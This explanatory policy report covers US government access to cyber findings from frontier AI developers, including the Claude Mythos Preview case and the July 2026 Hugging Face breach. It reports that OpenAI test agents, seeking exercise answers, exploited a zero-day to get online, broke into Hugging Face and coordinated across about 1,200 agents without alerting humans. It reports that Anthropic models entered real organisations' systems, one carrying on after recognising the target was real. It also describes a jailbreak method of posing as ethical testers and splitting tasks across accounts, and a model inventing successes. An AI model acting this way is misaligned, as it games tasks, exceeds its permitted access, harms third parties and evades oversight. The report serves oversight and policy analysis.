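# How the US government learns of cyber risks found by frontier AI developers, and what the law can require them to share

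## What the government wants to know, and which bodies can ask

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can now find and exploit weaknesses in software with little human help. Because developers test each new model privately before releasing it, a company can learn of a danger to national security before any government does. As of early December 2026, no federal statute imposes a general duty on developers to report such discoveries to the federal government. Officials rely largely on companies to tell them voluntarily, and Congress is debating whether that is enough.

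*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2026 of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it would once have been the obvious source of such news.

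A developer's staff have access to an unreleased model and the logs of what it did in testing. Once the model is on sale, they can also see how customers use it. An outside agency sees none of this unless the company gives it access.

Officials arguably should have been less surprised than they were. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that six large AI developers and technology companies support. His June testimony to a House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), noted that researchers in early 2025 had forecast a rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026 on a standard test of software engineering. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93% in April. Meserole conceded that policymakers' awareness of the trend had been "relatively low". The point is fair, but officials can only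 predict from the trend that models will find more flaws next year. They can't learn from it which flaws a company has just found, or in which products.

### How a flaw normally becomes public

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which handles civilian cyber defence within the Department of Homeland Security, wrote the guide with the NSA and three foreign partners. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the weakness to gain access. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker doesn't yet know about, so the maker has had zero days to fix it.

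Coordinated disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw privately and giving it time to issue a fix before anyone makes the flaw public. Suppose a researcher notices that the software a town uses to control its water pumps will accept any password longer than 200 characters. The researcher sends the maker a private report with a short demonstration. If the maker follows the guide, it acknowledges the report within two or three business days, judges how serious the flaw is, writes a fix and lets the researcher check it. The maker then releases the update with a public advisory and a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw, and the town installs the update.

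If the maker ignores the email, the researcher can take the report to CISA or to its partner CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the agency may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to reach an unresponsive maker, whether or not a patch exists. This puts pressure on the maker, but the process doesn't require the finder to tell the government about the flaw. If the maker does respond to the finder, the government may learn of the flaw only when the public does.

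The delay between releasing a fix and installing it matters more when an AI model finds the flaw, and so does secrecy. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) quotes a November letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds complained that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months, while AI helps attackers move faster than that. On secrecy, the CISA guide warns that a long embargo may not reduce risk, since attackers can find the same flaw independently, and that every extra party to the secret makes a leak more likely. Independent discovery is a realistic possibility. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in internet encryption on their own in 2026.

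### Four kinds of finding

A developer may know about more than software flaws. The government might want four different kinds of information, and a law that covers one can easily miss the others.

A *capability result* is evidence that a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit flaws unaided. According to Meserole, Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. Such a result involves no faulty product, so there is no maker to notify and nothing to patch. Officials can use it as a warning that a rival company's or an adversary's model may soon be able to do the same.

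A *third-party flaw* is a weakness that the model finds in someone else's software or in a shared standard. In the summer of 2025, Google disclosed that its Big Sleep agent had found roughly 20 zero-days in widely used open-source software. Coordinated disclosure works well for flaws like these, but much less well for a weakness in a shared encryption standard, because thousands of products may rely on the standard and no single maker can issue the fix.

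A *developer incident* is a security failure involving the developer's own models or systems. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox (the sealed-off environment where a company tests a model) and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI software. Anthropic then warned that its own models had also left their test environments and reached outside organisations without permission (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Companies probably have more reason to keep developer incidents quiet than any other finding. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit sceptical of new AI rules, told a House hearing on December 2 that such episodes "trace back to human decisions" about sandboxes, credentials and supervision. If he is right, a company that reports an incident honestly also has to disclose its own mistakes.

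The fourth kind is the *misuse report*, which gives evidence that a customer or intruder used the model to attack others. Meserole described groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea using AI agents to scout targets, break in and extract data, as well as malware that used general-purpose models to write malicious functions while it ran. A developer can report only the misuse it can see. When someone copies a model's abilities into another model and releases that model openly, attackers can run it on their own machines, where the original developer can't see what they do.

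One event can produce several findings, each for a different recipient. An agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's servers is both a developer incident and a capability result. If the agent used an unknown flaw to get in or out, there is also a third-party flaw to report. The flaw should go to the software's maker within days, the victim needs an account of the break-in, and a testing agency would want the evidence of capability.

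### The agencies and their powers

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 spread federal work on AI and cyber security across several bodies, almost none of which can compel a frontier developer to act.

| Body | Role | Power over a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Defends civilian federal networks, supports infrastructure operators, receives reports of flaws | Can ask. Its binding directives reach federal agencies only; a 2022 law, CIRCIA, separately directs it to require incident reports from critical infrastructure |
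| NSA | Breaks foreign codes, protects the most sensitive government networks, judges models' cyber abilities | Can ask, and can test models that developers offer; no licensing power |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA | Can ask and coordinate |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Evaluates AI models | Can test by agreement |
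| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws | Can ask; the June order gives it no power over models |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | Can ask |

CISA is an example of how narrow these powers are. Its statute lets it "detect, identify, and receive information" about vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, but this wording does not let it demand that information. The law defines a vulnerability broadly, including processes and procedures as well as hardware and software. A third-party flaw easily fits this definition, but a capability result hardly does, because it concerns what a model can do rather than a defect.

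CAISI has the most experience evaluating developers' models. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 notice from NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, reports more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards, or none, so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. Evaluators from other agencies can take part. The agreements allow classified testing, but CAISI's access depends on a company choosing to sign one.

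The June order moved the more important decision to the NSA, whose director determines, after classified tests, which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, which is meant to check reported flaws and coordinate patches with companies that volunteer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. The order creates channels for capability results and third-party flaws, but no comparable channel for developer incidents or misuse reports.

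The order also rules out using that part of its text to create mandatory licensing or pre-approval of new models. This is hard to reconcile with VandeHei's account that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei named neither the models nor a legal basis. If the account is right, the pressure must come from outside the order, whether from other departments' powers or from the companies' wish to stay on good terms with Washington.

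Commerce used such a power in June. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had held tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Politico reporting relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Those calls put pressure on Anthropic, but the Commerce letter that followed was legally binding. It required a licence before Anthropic could export or transfer two of its models, with penalties for disobedience. To comply, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Export controls restrict who may have a model, so they are a poor way to find out what the model has discovered.

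Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, has no comparable authority over AI companies, although he leads the president's "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) described the force as a group that coordinates federal AI work and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Clayton's influence comes from that access and from overseeing the NSA.

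### What Congress needs is different

The executive branch needs findings so that it can patch a network, warn a utility, or catch an intruder. This requires technical detail, delivered quickly and often in secret. Congress needs to know whether the existing arrangements work, what to fund, and what to put into law. A committee can usually do without the exploit code, but it needs to know that an incident happened, when the company told someone, and what officials did next.

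Secrecy that helps the first purpose can defeat the second. The NSA and the developers kept their encryption discussions private for months. That may well have been wise, but during that time lawmakers who hadn't been told had little chance to judge how either side was handling the matter. The founders of a new House caucus on AI safety argued in November that the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's disclosures showed a need for Congress "to better understand these risks". Cantwell and Rounds addressed their letter to Clayton. Congress can ask the company or the agency that the company told, and either can be slow to answer.

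### From asking to compelling

A request is the government's weakest way of getting information, because a company can decline, or agree and then do less than officials hoped. When the administration asked developers to pause their work on breaking encryption, VandeHei could not confirm whether they all did.

A voluntary agreement is firmer because both sides know in advance what the company will hand over. The June order offers one, under which developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could fail if big developers stay out, the criteria cover too few models, or the review is too short to find the danger. Companies also make public promises in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues,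 2025) graded the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria and found a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" made it hard to tell whether a company had broken a promise. The study graded only documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its policy suggests.

A contract condition is enforceable, at least against a company that wants the contract. The Pentagon has agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A customer of that size could insist on prompt notice of incidents, but it could not bind a developer that doesn't sell to the Pentagon.

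Legal protection for sharing doesn't fit this scale well, because it doesn't require anyone to share. It ranks above contracts only because it takes an act of Congress and can cover a whole industry at once. It is meant to remove companies' reasons for not sharing. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what developers may share with each other under antitrust and export law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects companies that share certain threat data.

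Under a reporting duty, a company must report a specified event by a deadline, even if no official has asked or suspects anything. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) covers the December hearing, where Morgan Plummer of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to make developers report serious incidents to federal regulators. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, first wanted to know where existing laws fall short, and named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute. He also worried that a rule that took two or three years to make would be out of date when it arrived. That worry has some force, because a duty covers only the events its drafters thought to define. His point about existing laws is a weaker answer to Plummer, because an anti-hacking law punishes people who break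 into computers, and prosecutors can't use it until somebody tells them about a break-in.

The most forceful of these tools against a particular company is a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony with penalties for refusal. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats promised at the same hearing to open investigations once they take control of the House in January. But whoever drafts a subpoena has to know roughly what to ask for. A committee that had never heard of the encryption work in the summer of 2026 would have had no reason to demand the records.

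## Claude Mythos Preview: who in government was told, and who had access

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to spy on organisations around the world. The report gave Congress a rough idea of what to ask about, and members of both parties tried to find out how much the government had known, with little success. They had the same difficulty the following spring, when Anthropic announced a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview.

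### The espionage campaign of 2025

Logan Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. On December 17 he described the campaign to two House subcommittees, and his testimony appears in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

The attackers targeted about 30 foreign governments and global companies. A human operator gave Claude a target. Claude mapped the target's network, searched it for weak spots with ordinary open-source tools, tried to break in, and sorted whatever it extracted by intelligence value. The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by claiming they were doing ethical security testing, and they split the job across many accounts so that each piece looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, roughly what a ten-person team would do under one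 manager.

Most of the break-ins failed. Claude sometimes made up credentials or claimed successes it hadn't had, so the operators had to check its results. Defenders already knew the techniques it used.

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and "coordinated with authorities". It also took steps to pass technical indicators to other frontier developers under threat-sharing agreements. Some officials, whom Graham did not name, therefore probably knew by about the end of September, well before the public did.

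Senators Maggie Hassan (D-N.H.) and Joni Ernst (R-Iowa) had already written to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to ask what his office had discussed with Anthropic and how other agencies had responded. In the letter, which Cybersecurity Dive covered, they also asked whether the group had attacked American targets, whether any of those attacks had worked, and whether the White House knew of similar incidents. Cairncross's office did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

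The December hearing left the matter just as unclear. Representative Dale Strong of Alabama asked what visibility Homeland Security and CISA have when someone misuses an AI tool in this way. Graham replied that he was "not familiar with the specific visibility". Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma asked which part of Homeland Security had been working with Anthropic, because he wanted to thank it. Graham offered to follow up.

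There may be an innocent explanation, since Graham runs a research team and someone else at Anthropic probably made the calls. But all four witnesses came from private companies, so nobody there could speak for Homeland Security. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said he hoped to question CISA officials soon.

Graham wanted stronger channels for sharing evidence of misuse, like those that critical infrastructure sectors already have. When Troy Carter of Louisiana asked Graham whether he was comfortable with the rate of sharing, Graham said that sharing "should always happen faster and more".

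### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos and said it would not release the model to the public. A letter that 35 House members sent to Cairncross on May 13 summarises the company's claims (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of high-severity zero-days across every major operating system and web browser, including some that had survived years of human review and automated testing. It also said the model could write working exploits, chain several flaws into one attack, and help people without expertise find serious flaws.

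Anthropic announced the capability result to everyone at once, but it withheld details of most of the third-party software flaws behind it because more than 99% were still unpatched that day. Anyone could read that every major browser had serious flaws, but few people outside Anthropic could know where they were.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. The first group had about 40 members. eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* listed Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, along with several governments and some financial institutions. By mid-June the programme had about 150 partners in more than 15 countries, according to *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (The CyberSec Guru, 2026),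 a security blog's review of the press coverage.

In April, unauthorised users reportedly got around the restrictions on Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, which made the case a developer incident as well. In their letter, the 35 House members cited Reuters for this, Axios for CISA's lack of access to the model, and the *Wall Street Journal* for the White House's opposition to Anthropic's plan to widen access. Judging by the letter, members of Congress were relying on the press for information about their own government, though they may have had private information that they couldn't publish.

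### What the companies showed Congress

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reported on April 28 that the two companies had each given a classified briefing to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in late April. OpenAI was releasing its own cyber model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers. The company said it had also briefed other House and Senate committees that week, and the White House. A committee aide described the sessions as "proactive engagement". Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chairman, said they helped make sure that "Congress is asking the right questions".

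The members had their own closed session with Anthropic on May 13. It included a live demonstration of Mythos working through software flaws, one of the first that any company had given Congress, according to an aide quoted in Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*. The absentees included Thompson and the cyber subcommittee's two leaders, chairman Andy Ogles and senior Democrat Delia Ramirez, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Ogles planned to hold a hearing, and committee Democrats asked for a classified briefing.

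A demonstration is a good way to show what a model can do, but members can't learn from it which products are vulnerable or whether anyone in government has the list. At the session, some members asked Anthropic whether federal agencies were using Mythos and where CISA stood. It is strange that they asked a company, since CISA answers to that committee.

General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, briefed the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, and its vice chairman, Mark Warner.

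### Which agencies could use the model

A briefing is no substitute for access. The table combines what Axios, CyberScoop and Government Executive reported in April and May.

| Body | What it heard about Mythos | Could it use Mythos? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Enough for its director to brief two senators | Yes, according to several reports |
| Defense Department | Details not public | Yes, by its own account, to look for flaws |
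| CISA | A briefing from Anthropic on the model's capabilities | Not in April; reportedly still without full access in mid-May |
| Commerce Department | A briefing from Anthropic on the model's capabilities | Unclear |
| House Homeland Security Committee | Classified staff briefings in April; a live demonstration for members in May | No |

An agency that has the model can find flaws in third-party software itself instead of waiting for a company to report them. The NSA was mainly scanning its own systems, according to Axios reporting relayed by The CyberSec Guru. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the agency also tried the model on Microsoft's software. CISA could pass on what Anthropic had told it about Mythos, but it couldn't run the model on the control software of a water utility that asked for help.

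The reason CISA lacked access is harder to establish, but the most obvious possible explanation is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The CyberSec Guru traces the dispute to a contract of about $200 million from July 2025, which barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth reportedly demanded that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. In late February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, telling defence contractors to avoid its products, and Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out over six months. Anthropic sued in March.

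The phase-out order gave both CISA and the NSA a formal reason to avoid Mythos, and the NSA is part of the department that issued the designation. So the designation can't fully explain why the NSA had access and CISA didn't. It probably made access depend on how much an agency wanted the model and how much political cover it had, and the NSA had more of both. Anthropic also chose its partners, and the White House reportedly resisted a longer list. Public accounts don't establish which of these factors kept CISA out. House members asked Anthropic on May 13 whether the legal fight was affecting CISA, which suggests that they didn't know either.

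Access stayed uneven into the summer. In a letter in early June, Sen. Warner asked the Treasury whether it had any of the new cyber-capable models for testing, and how it was coordinating with CISA and the intelligence agencies. Trump's June 2 order put the Treasury in charge of the new clearinghouse for software flaws, which these models can find. When Anthropic shut off its two newest models later that month to comply with the Commerce Department's export directive, the NSA kept its access to Mythos Preview, according to The CyberSec Guru. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the leading testers of advanced models, lost its access to Mythos.

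### Warner's account of the classified systems

Warner gave the most alarming description of what the NSA had learned. On June 11 he told the Senate Banking Committee, citing Rudd, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses for the hearing, one from a trade association and three from research institutes, so no witness from the NSA or Anthropic was there to confirm or correct his account.

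Warner was arguing for compulsory testing of models before release, not accusing Anthropic of anything. Virtual Uncle's newsletter *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes him more fully as saying "thank God it was Anthropic" and warning against relying on voluntary tests if a less ethical chief executive had such a model. Social media users recast his remarks as an announcement by the NSA that an AI had hacked it, which nobody had claimed.

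Finley (2026) reported a milder account for the Associated Press on June 23, in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. An unnamed US official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, through Project Glasswing, on highly sensitive government systems. The official said the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

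Warner's "broke into" describes an actual intrusion, which goes much further than finding a vulnerability. Shashank Joshi, whose article in *The Economist* spread the quotation, thought it would be a mistake to read the line literally. He suspected that the result depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out the caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The CyberSec Guru pointed out that no agency had published a technical report or said which systems were involved. It also noted that Rudd's career had been in special operations rather than cyber work. His background is a reason for caution about the wording, but a general who leads an agency of specialists is unlikely to have invented the result.

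The evidence supports a narrower but still serious version of Warner's claim: in an authorised test, Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in some of the government's best-protected systems. It is not publicly known how many it found or whether it could have exploited them.

In June, more than 100 security specialists and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the government to oppose the export directive. They called Anthropic's Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks", and many said they regularly used other models for security work. If they were right, a government that questioned only Anthropic would miss much of what other models could find.

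The NSA's director told two senators about the test in private. Most other members of Congress probably heard of it when one of those senators mentioned it in an open hearing on a different subject, and they had no technical account to check the remark against.

### Schumer's questions for Homeland Security

Some lawmakers had been more concerned with who would pass on Mythos's findings than with the findings themselves. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, wrote on May 7 to Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, about state and local governments, which run or oversee hospitals, water systems, schools and elections, often with very few security staff. In the letter, published by Senate Democrats (2026), he cited researchers' estimates that comparable models would be widely available within six to twelve months.

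Schumer asked Mullin six questions. The first two were how the department would work with these governments and their suppliers to assess the risks to critical systems before then, and how it would share news of AI-discovered flaws with them in real time. He also asked how fixes would reach the people who own and operate the equipment, and how the department would help them patch quickly. The last two questions were about access to secure places for testing, and about finding and training staff with AI skills. He wanted a plan by July 1.

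These questions concern the last stage of disclosure. Mythos might find that a town's pump software accepts an overlong password, and Anthropic might promptly report the flaw to the maker, but the town could still hear nothing for months. The body best placed to pass on such a warning was the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which Homeland Security designated in 2010 as the main source of threat monitoring and warnings for state and local governments. The department suspended the center's funding in 2025, although Congress had mandated the money. Schumer added that CISA had lacked a Senate-confirmed director throughout Trump's second term and that the president hadn't named a candidate.

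### The 35-member letter

The letter of May 13 was broader. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led it. They and their colleagues asked Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together, with CISA in the lead on coordinating and fixing flaws. They made seven requests:

1. A plan for large volumes of flaw reports. Agencies, software makers and the volunteers who maintain open-source code would need to verify reports, remove duplicates, rank them by severity and protect exploit code while makers prepared fixes. The plan should also include advice for customers when no patch exists, and explain what role, if any, the government has in securing systems it doesn't own.
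2. A protected way to identify the software components that the most important products depend on. The members didn't want the government to publish "a target map for adversaries", so only vetted people would see the sensitive parts.
3. Help with finding and fixing flaws. Officials would encourage developers to give open-source maintainers and non-profit security groups early access, free or at reduced cost. They would also help infrastructure operators test and install patches, especially where old equipment or a small staff slows the work.
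4. A framework for sensitive findings, to settle what anyone may read, what only the affected maker or vetted defenders may see, and what must stay in restricted government channels. It would cover exploit code, evaluations of what models can do, and dangerous biological findings.
5. A voluntary scheme under which developers give vetted defenders early access to their models. It would set out who qualifies, how to monitor abuse and how to withdraw access, and it would make sure that CISA gets the tools.
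6. A process for noticing sudden jumps in capability. Evaluators would establish which flaws a model can reliably find, and at what cost. Congress would get timely briefings, and officials would plan for emergencies such as the theft of a model.
7. A list of the barriers that need action by Congress.

The last request bears most directly on the law. The members named confidentiality, antitrust and liability as possible barriers. Rival developers that compare notes on a flaw, for instance, may worry that a regulator will call it collusion. A company that tells an agency about a customer's system may breach a contract, and someone may sue if the warning is wrong. The members asked whether Congress should add protections for competitors that share sensitive cyber and biological information, for example by amending the 2015 sharing act. They also raised support for open-source maintainers and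 a federal system for accrediting the defenders who receive powerful tools.

The members ended by asking whether existing law would be sufficient if "involuntary patching" became necessary because attackers were about to exploit a flaw and the ordinary patching process couldn't cope. The term presumably means changing software on someone's machines without their consent. The members didn't propose such a power.

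Of the things the government needs to know, the letter best covers third-party flaws and capability results. Its emergency planning touches on developer incidents, such as unauthorised access to a restricted model, and its access scheme provides for monitoring misuse. But none of the seven requests would require a developer to report anything. The members were asking one White House office to design a voluntary system, and their letter couldn't force that office to act. They asked for a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45 days, by June 27.

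Axios reported at the time that the White House was already working on its own response, but that disagreement over how aggressive new rules should be had slowed the work. The order that followed in June assigned the clearinghouse to the Treasury rather than CISA.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

Latta and his colleagues put volume first on their list, and Anthropic's own figures show why. When it announced Mythos, the company had found thousands of serious flaws, and fewer than 1% of them had a patch.

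That proportion probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it was, because a flaw reported the day before the announcement would count as unpatched even if its maintainer was diligent. But the total matters too, because models can now find flaws quickly, while fixing them still takes people who understand the code, and for much open-source software those people are volunteers.

A fix also protects organisations only once they install it. At the December 2025 hearing, Michael Coates, a security investor who formerly worked at Twitter and Mozilla, cited pre-Mythos figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of the known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do it. Attackers took a median of five days to begin mass exploitation of flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack.

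Coordinated disclosure works poorly for thousands of flaws at once. The threat of publication works when one company is slow to fix one flaw, but publishing thousands before they are fixed would give attackers a list of weaknesses to exploit. Waiting is also risky, because attackers with their own models may find the same flaws.

A law that made developers send CISA every flaw they found in third-party software would run into the same problem. The agency would have to sort thousands of reports and decide which ones a power company needs to hear about immediately. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026) reports that CISA had lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025, mostly senior career officials. Without more staff, and probably a model of its own to help check the reports, CISA would be unable to act on much of what it received.

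## The Hugging Face breach: what Congress asked and what it could compel

Anthropic chose when to announce Mythos, but in July 2026 the news came from the victim of a break-in, Hugging Face, which reported it to law enforcement without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. Over the next two months, members of Congress sent OpenAI letters containing several dozen questions, but the letters did not legally require the company to answer.

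### How the agents got out

OpenAI was testing how well two models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, and the other was a stronger research model that OpenAI never meant to release. To measure their full ability, OpenAI ran them without some of the usual safeguards, in an environment with no direct connection to the internet.

The agents were supposed to solve a set of exercises, but some agents looked for the answers instead. They got online through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog product that supplied software to the test environment, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. Between July 11 and 13 they got into its internal systems, partly with login details that people had left exposed on the web. OpenAI says in its August 26 technical report that the agents took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and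 downloaded four private code repositories.

Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had traded messages on a board improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. None alerted a human, according to a summary of the findings in a September letter from the Office of Representative Greg Casar (2026).

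### Who knew, and when

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Agents got around its internet controls on May 26, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the hacking test, which they decided not to stop. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a copy of Artifactory. OpenAI took that copy offline, told JFrog about the flaw the next day, and resumed testing on July 7. By July 8 agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have triggered an earlier response.

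JFrog heard about the third-party flaw within a day because coordinated disclosure is an established practice and security teams know whom to contact. There was no equivalent practice for developer incidents such as the takeover of the test system. OpenAI's public accounts don't mention telling any agency about the takeover at the time.

Later that month Anthropic found incidents of its own. The table sets the two companies' dates side by side.

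| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at outside organisations | July 11–13 at Hugging Face | Earliest in April |
| Developer finds out | Alert on July 19, link to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 23–24 |
| Developer tells the victim | July 20, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | July 27; by July 30 it had reached two of three |
| Developer tells a federal agency | No public date | No public date |
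| Publication | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 | July 30 |

The date OpenAI found out that its agent was responsible is in dispute. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, two people told Reuters that the company realised on July 16, when Hugging Face published its account. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer, to check whether its own data was safe. If the Reuters sources are right, OpenAI already suspected its own agents by then. Internal messages could probably settle the question.

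It is even harder to establish what the government knew. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said on July 16 that the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know which model had powered the attack. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), the agency was the FBI, and it had the report before OpenAI noticed its agents' activity. On that account, the federal government first heard of the break-in from the victim, which did not know who was responsible.

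A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, but didn't say when or by whom, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. OpenAI (2026) didn't name any agency in its July 21 public statement or later updates. The August report's table of key events, which runs to July 20, has no entry for notifying one. If OpenAI called CISA or the NSA privately, as it may well have, it hasn't said when.

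### What Anthropic found in its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered organisations' systems without permission, affecting three organisations in all.

In the most serious case, a model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the target was real but carried on. Another model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The third model, which was the newest, broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

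Anthropic stresses that its models didn't break out of anything. It had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open. The distinction is reasonable when judging the models, though it probably doesn't reassure the three organisations much. It also matters for reporting laws, because a duty to report models that "escape" might miss all three incidents.

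The two organisations that Anthropic reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions, so neither could have alerted the FBI as Hugging Face did. The public knows about the intrusions because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. Its post doesn't mention telling any government body.

### The House letters

On July 29, Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for a hearing, as Common Dreams reported in *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. Two days later the leaders of the House cyber subcommittee, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), set no deadline and listed no questions. They also wrote that safety guardrails can hinder defenders, a problem that later letters mostly left out. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the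 attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the work, so the company had to use an open model on its own machines.

Casar and Doris Matsui went much further on August 10. Their letter to OpenAI (Office of Representative Greg Casar, 2026) had 29 signatures and 23 questions, with answers due on August 24. Most were about the breach itself: when the agents got out, whether anyone was monitoring them, whether anyone had warned the company, and whether it was safe to resume training. A few would have helped Congress work out what the government had known.

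In question 13, the members asked how often in the past year a model used inside OpenAI had gone beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government body, an affected company or the public. This is the most useful question in the letter, because it covers developer incidents that no outsider has heard of. In question 16, they asked how many previously unknown flaws the models had found in third-party software, and whether OpenAI had reported them to the software's maintainers and to CISA. In question 21, they asked what rules the company had for reporting an incident, whether it had followed them, and whether it had told law enforcement or any agency about the Hugging Face breach. Question 11, on how OpenAI had rated the models' dangerous abilities under its own safety policy, came closest to covering capability results.

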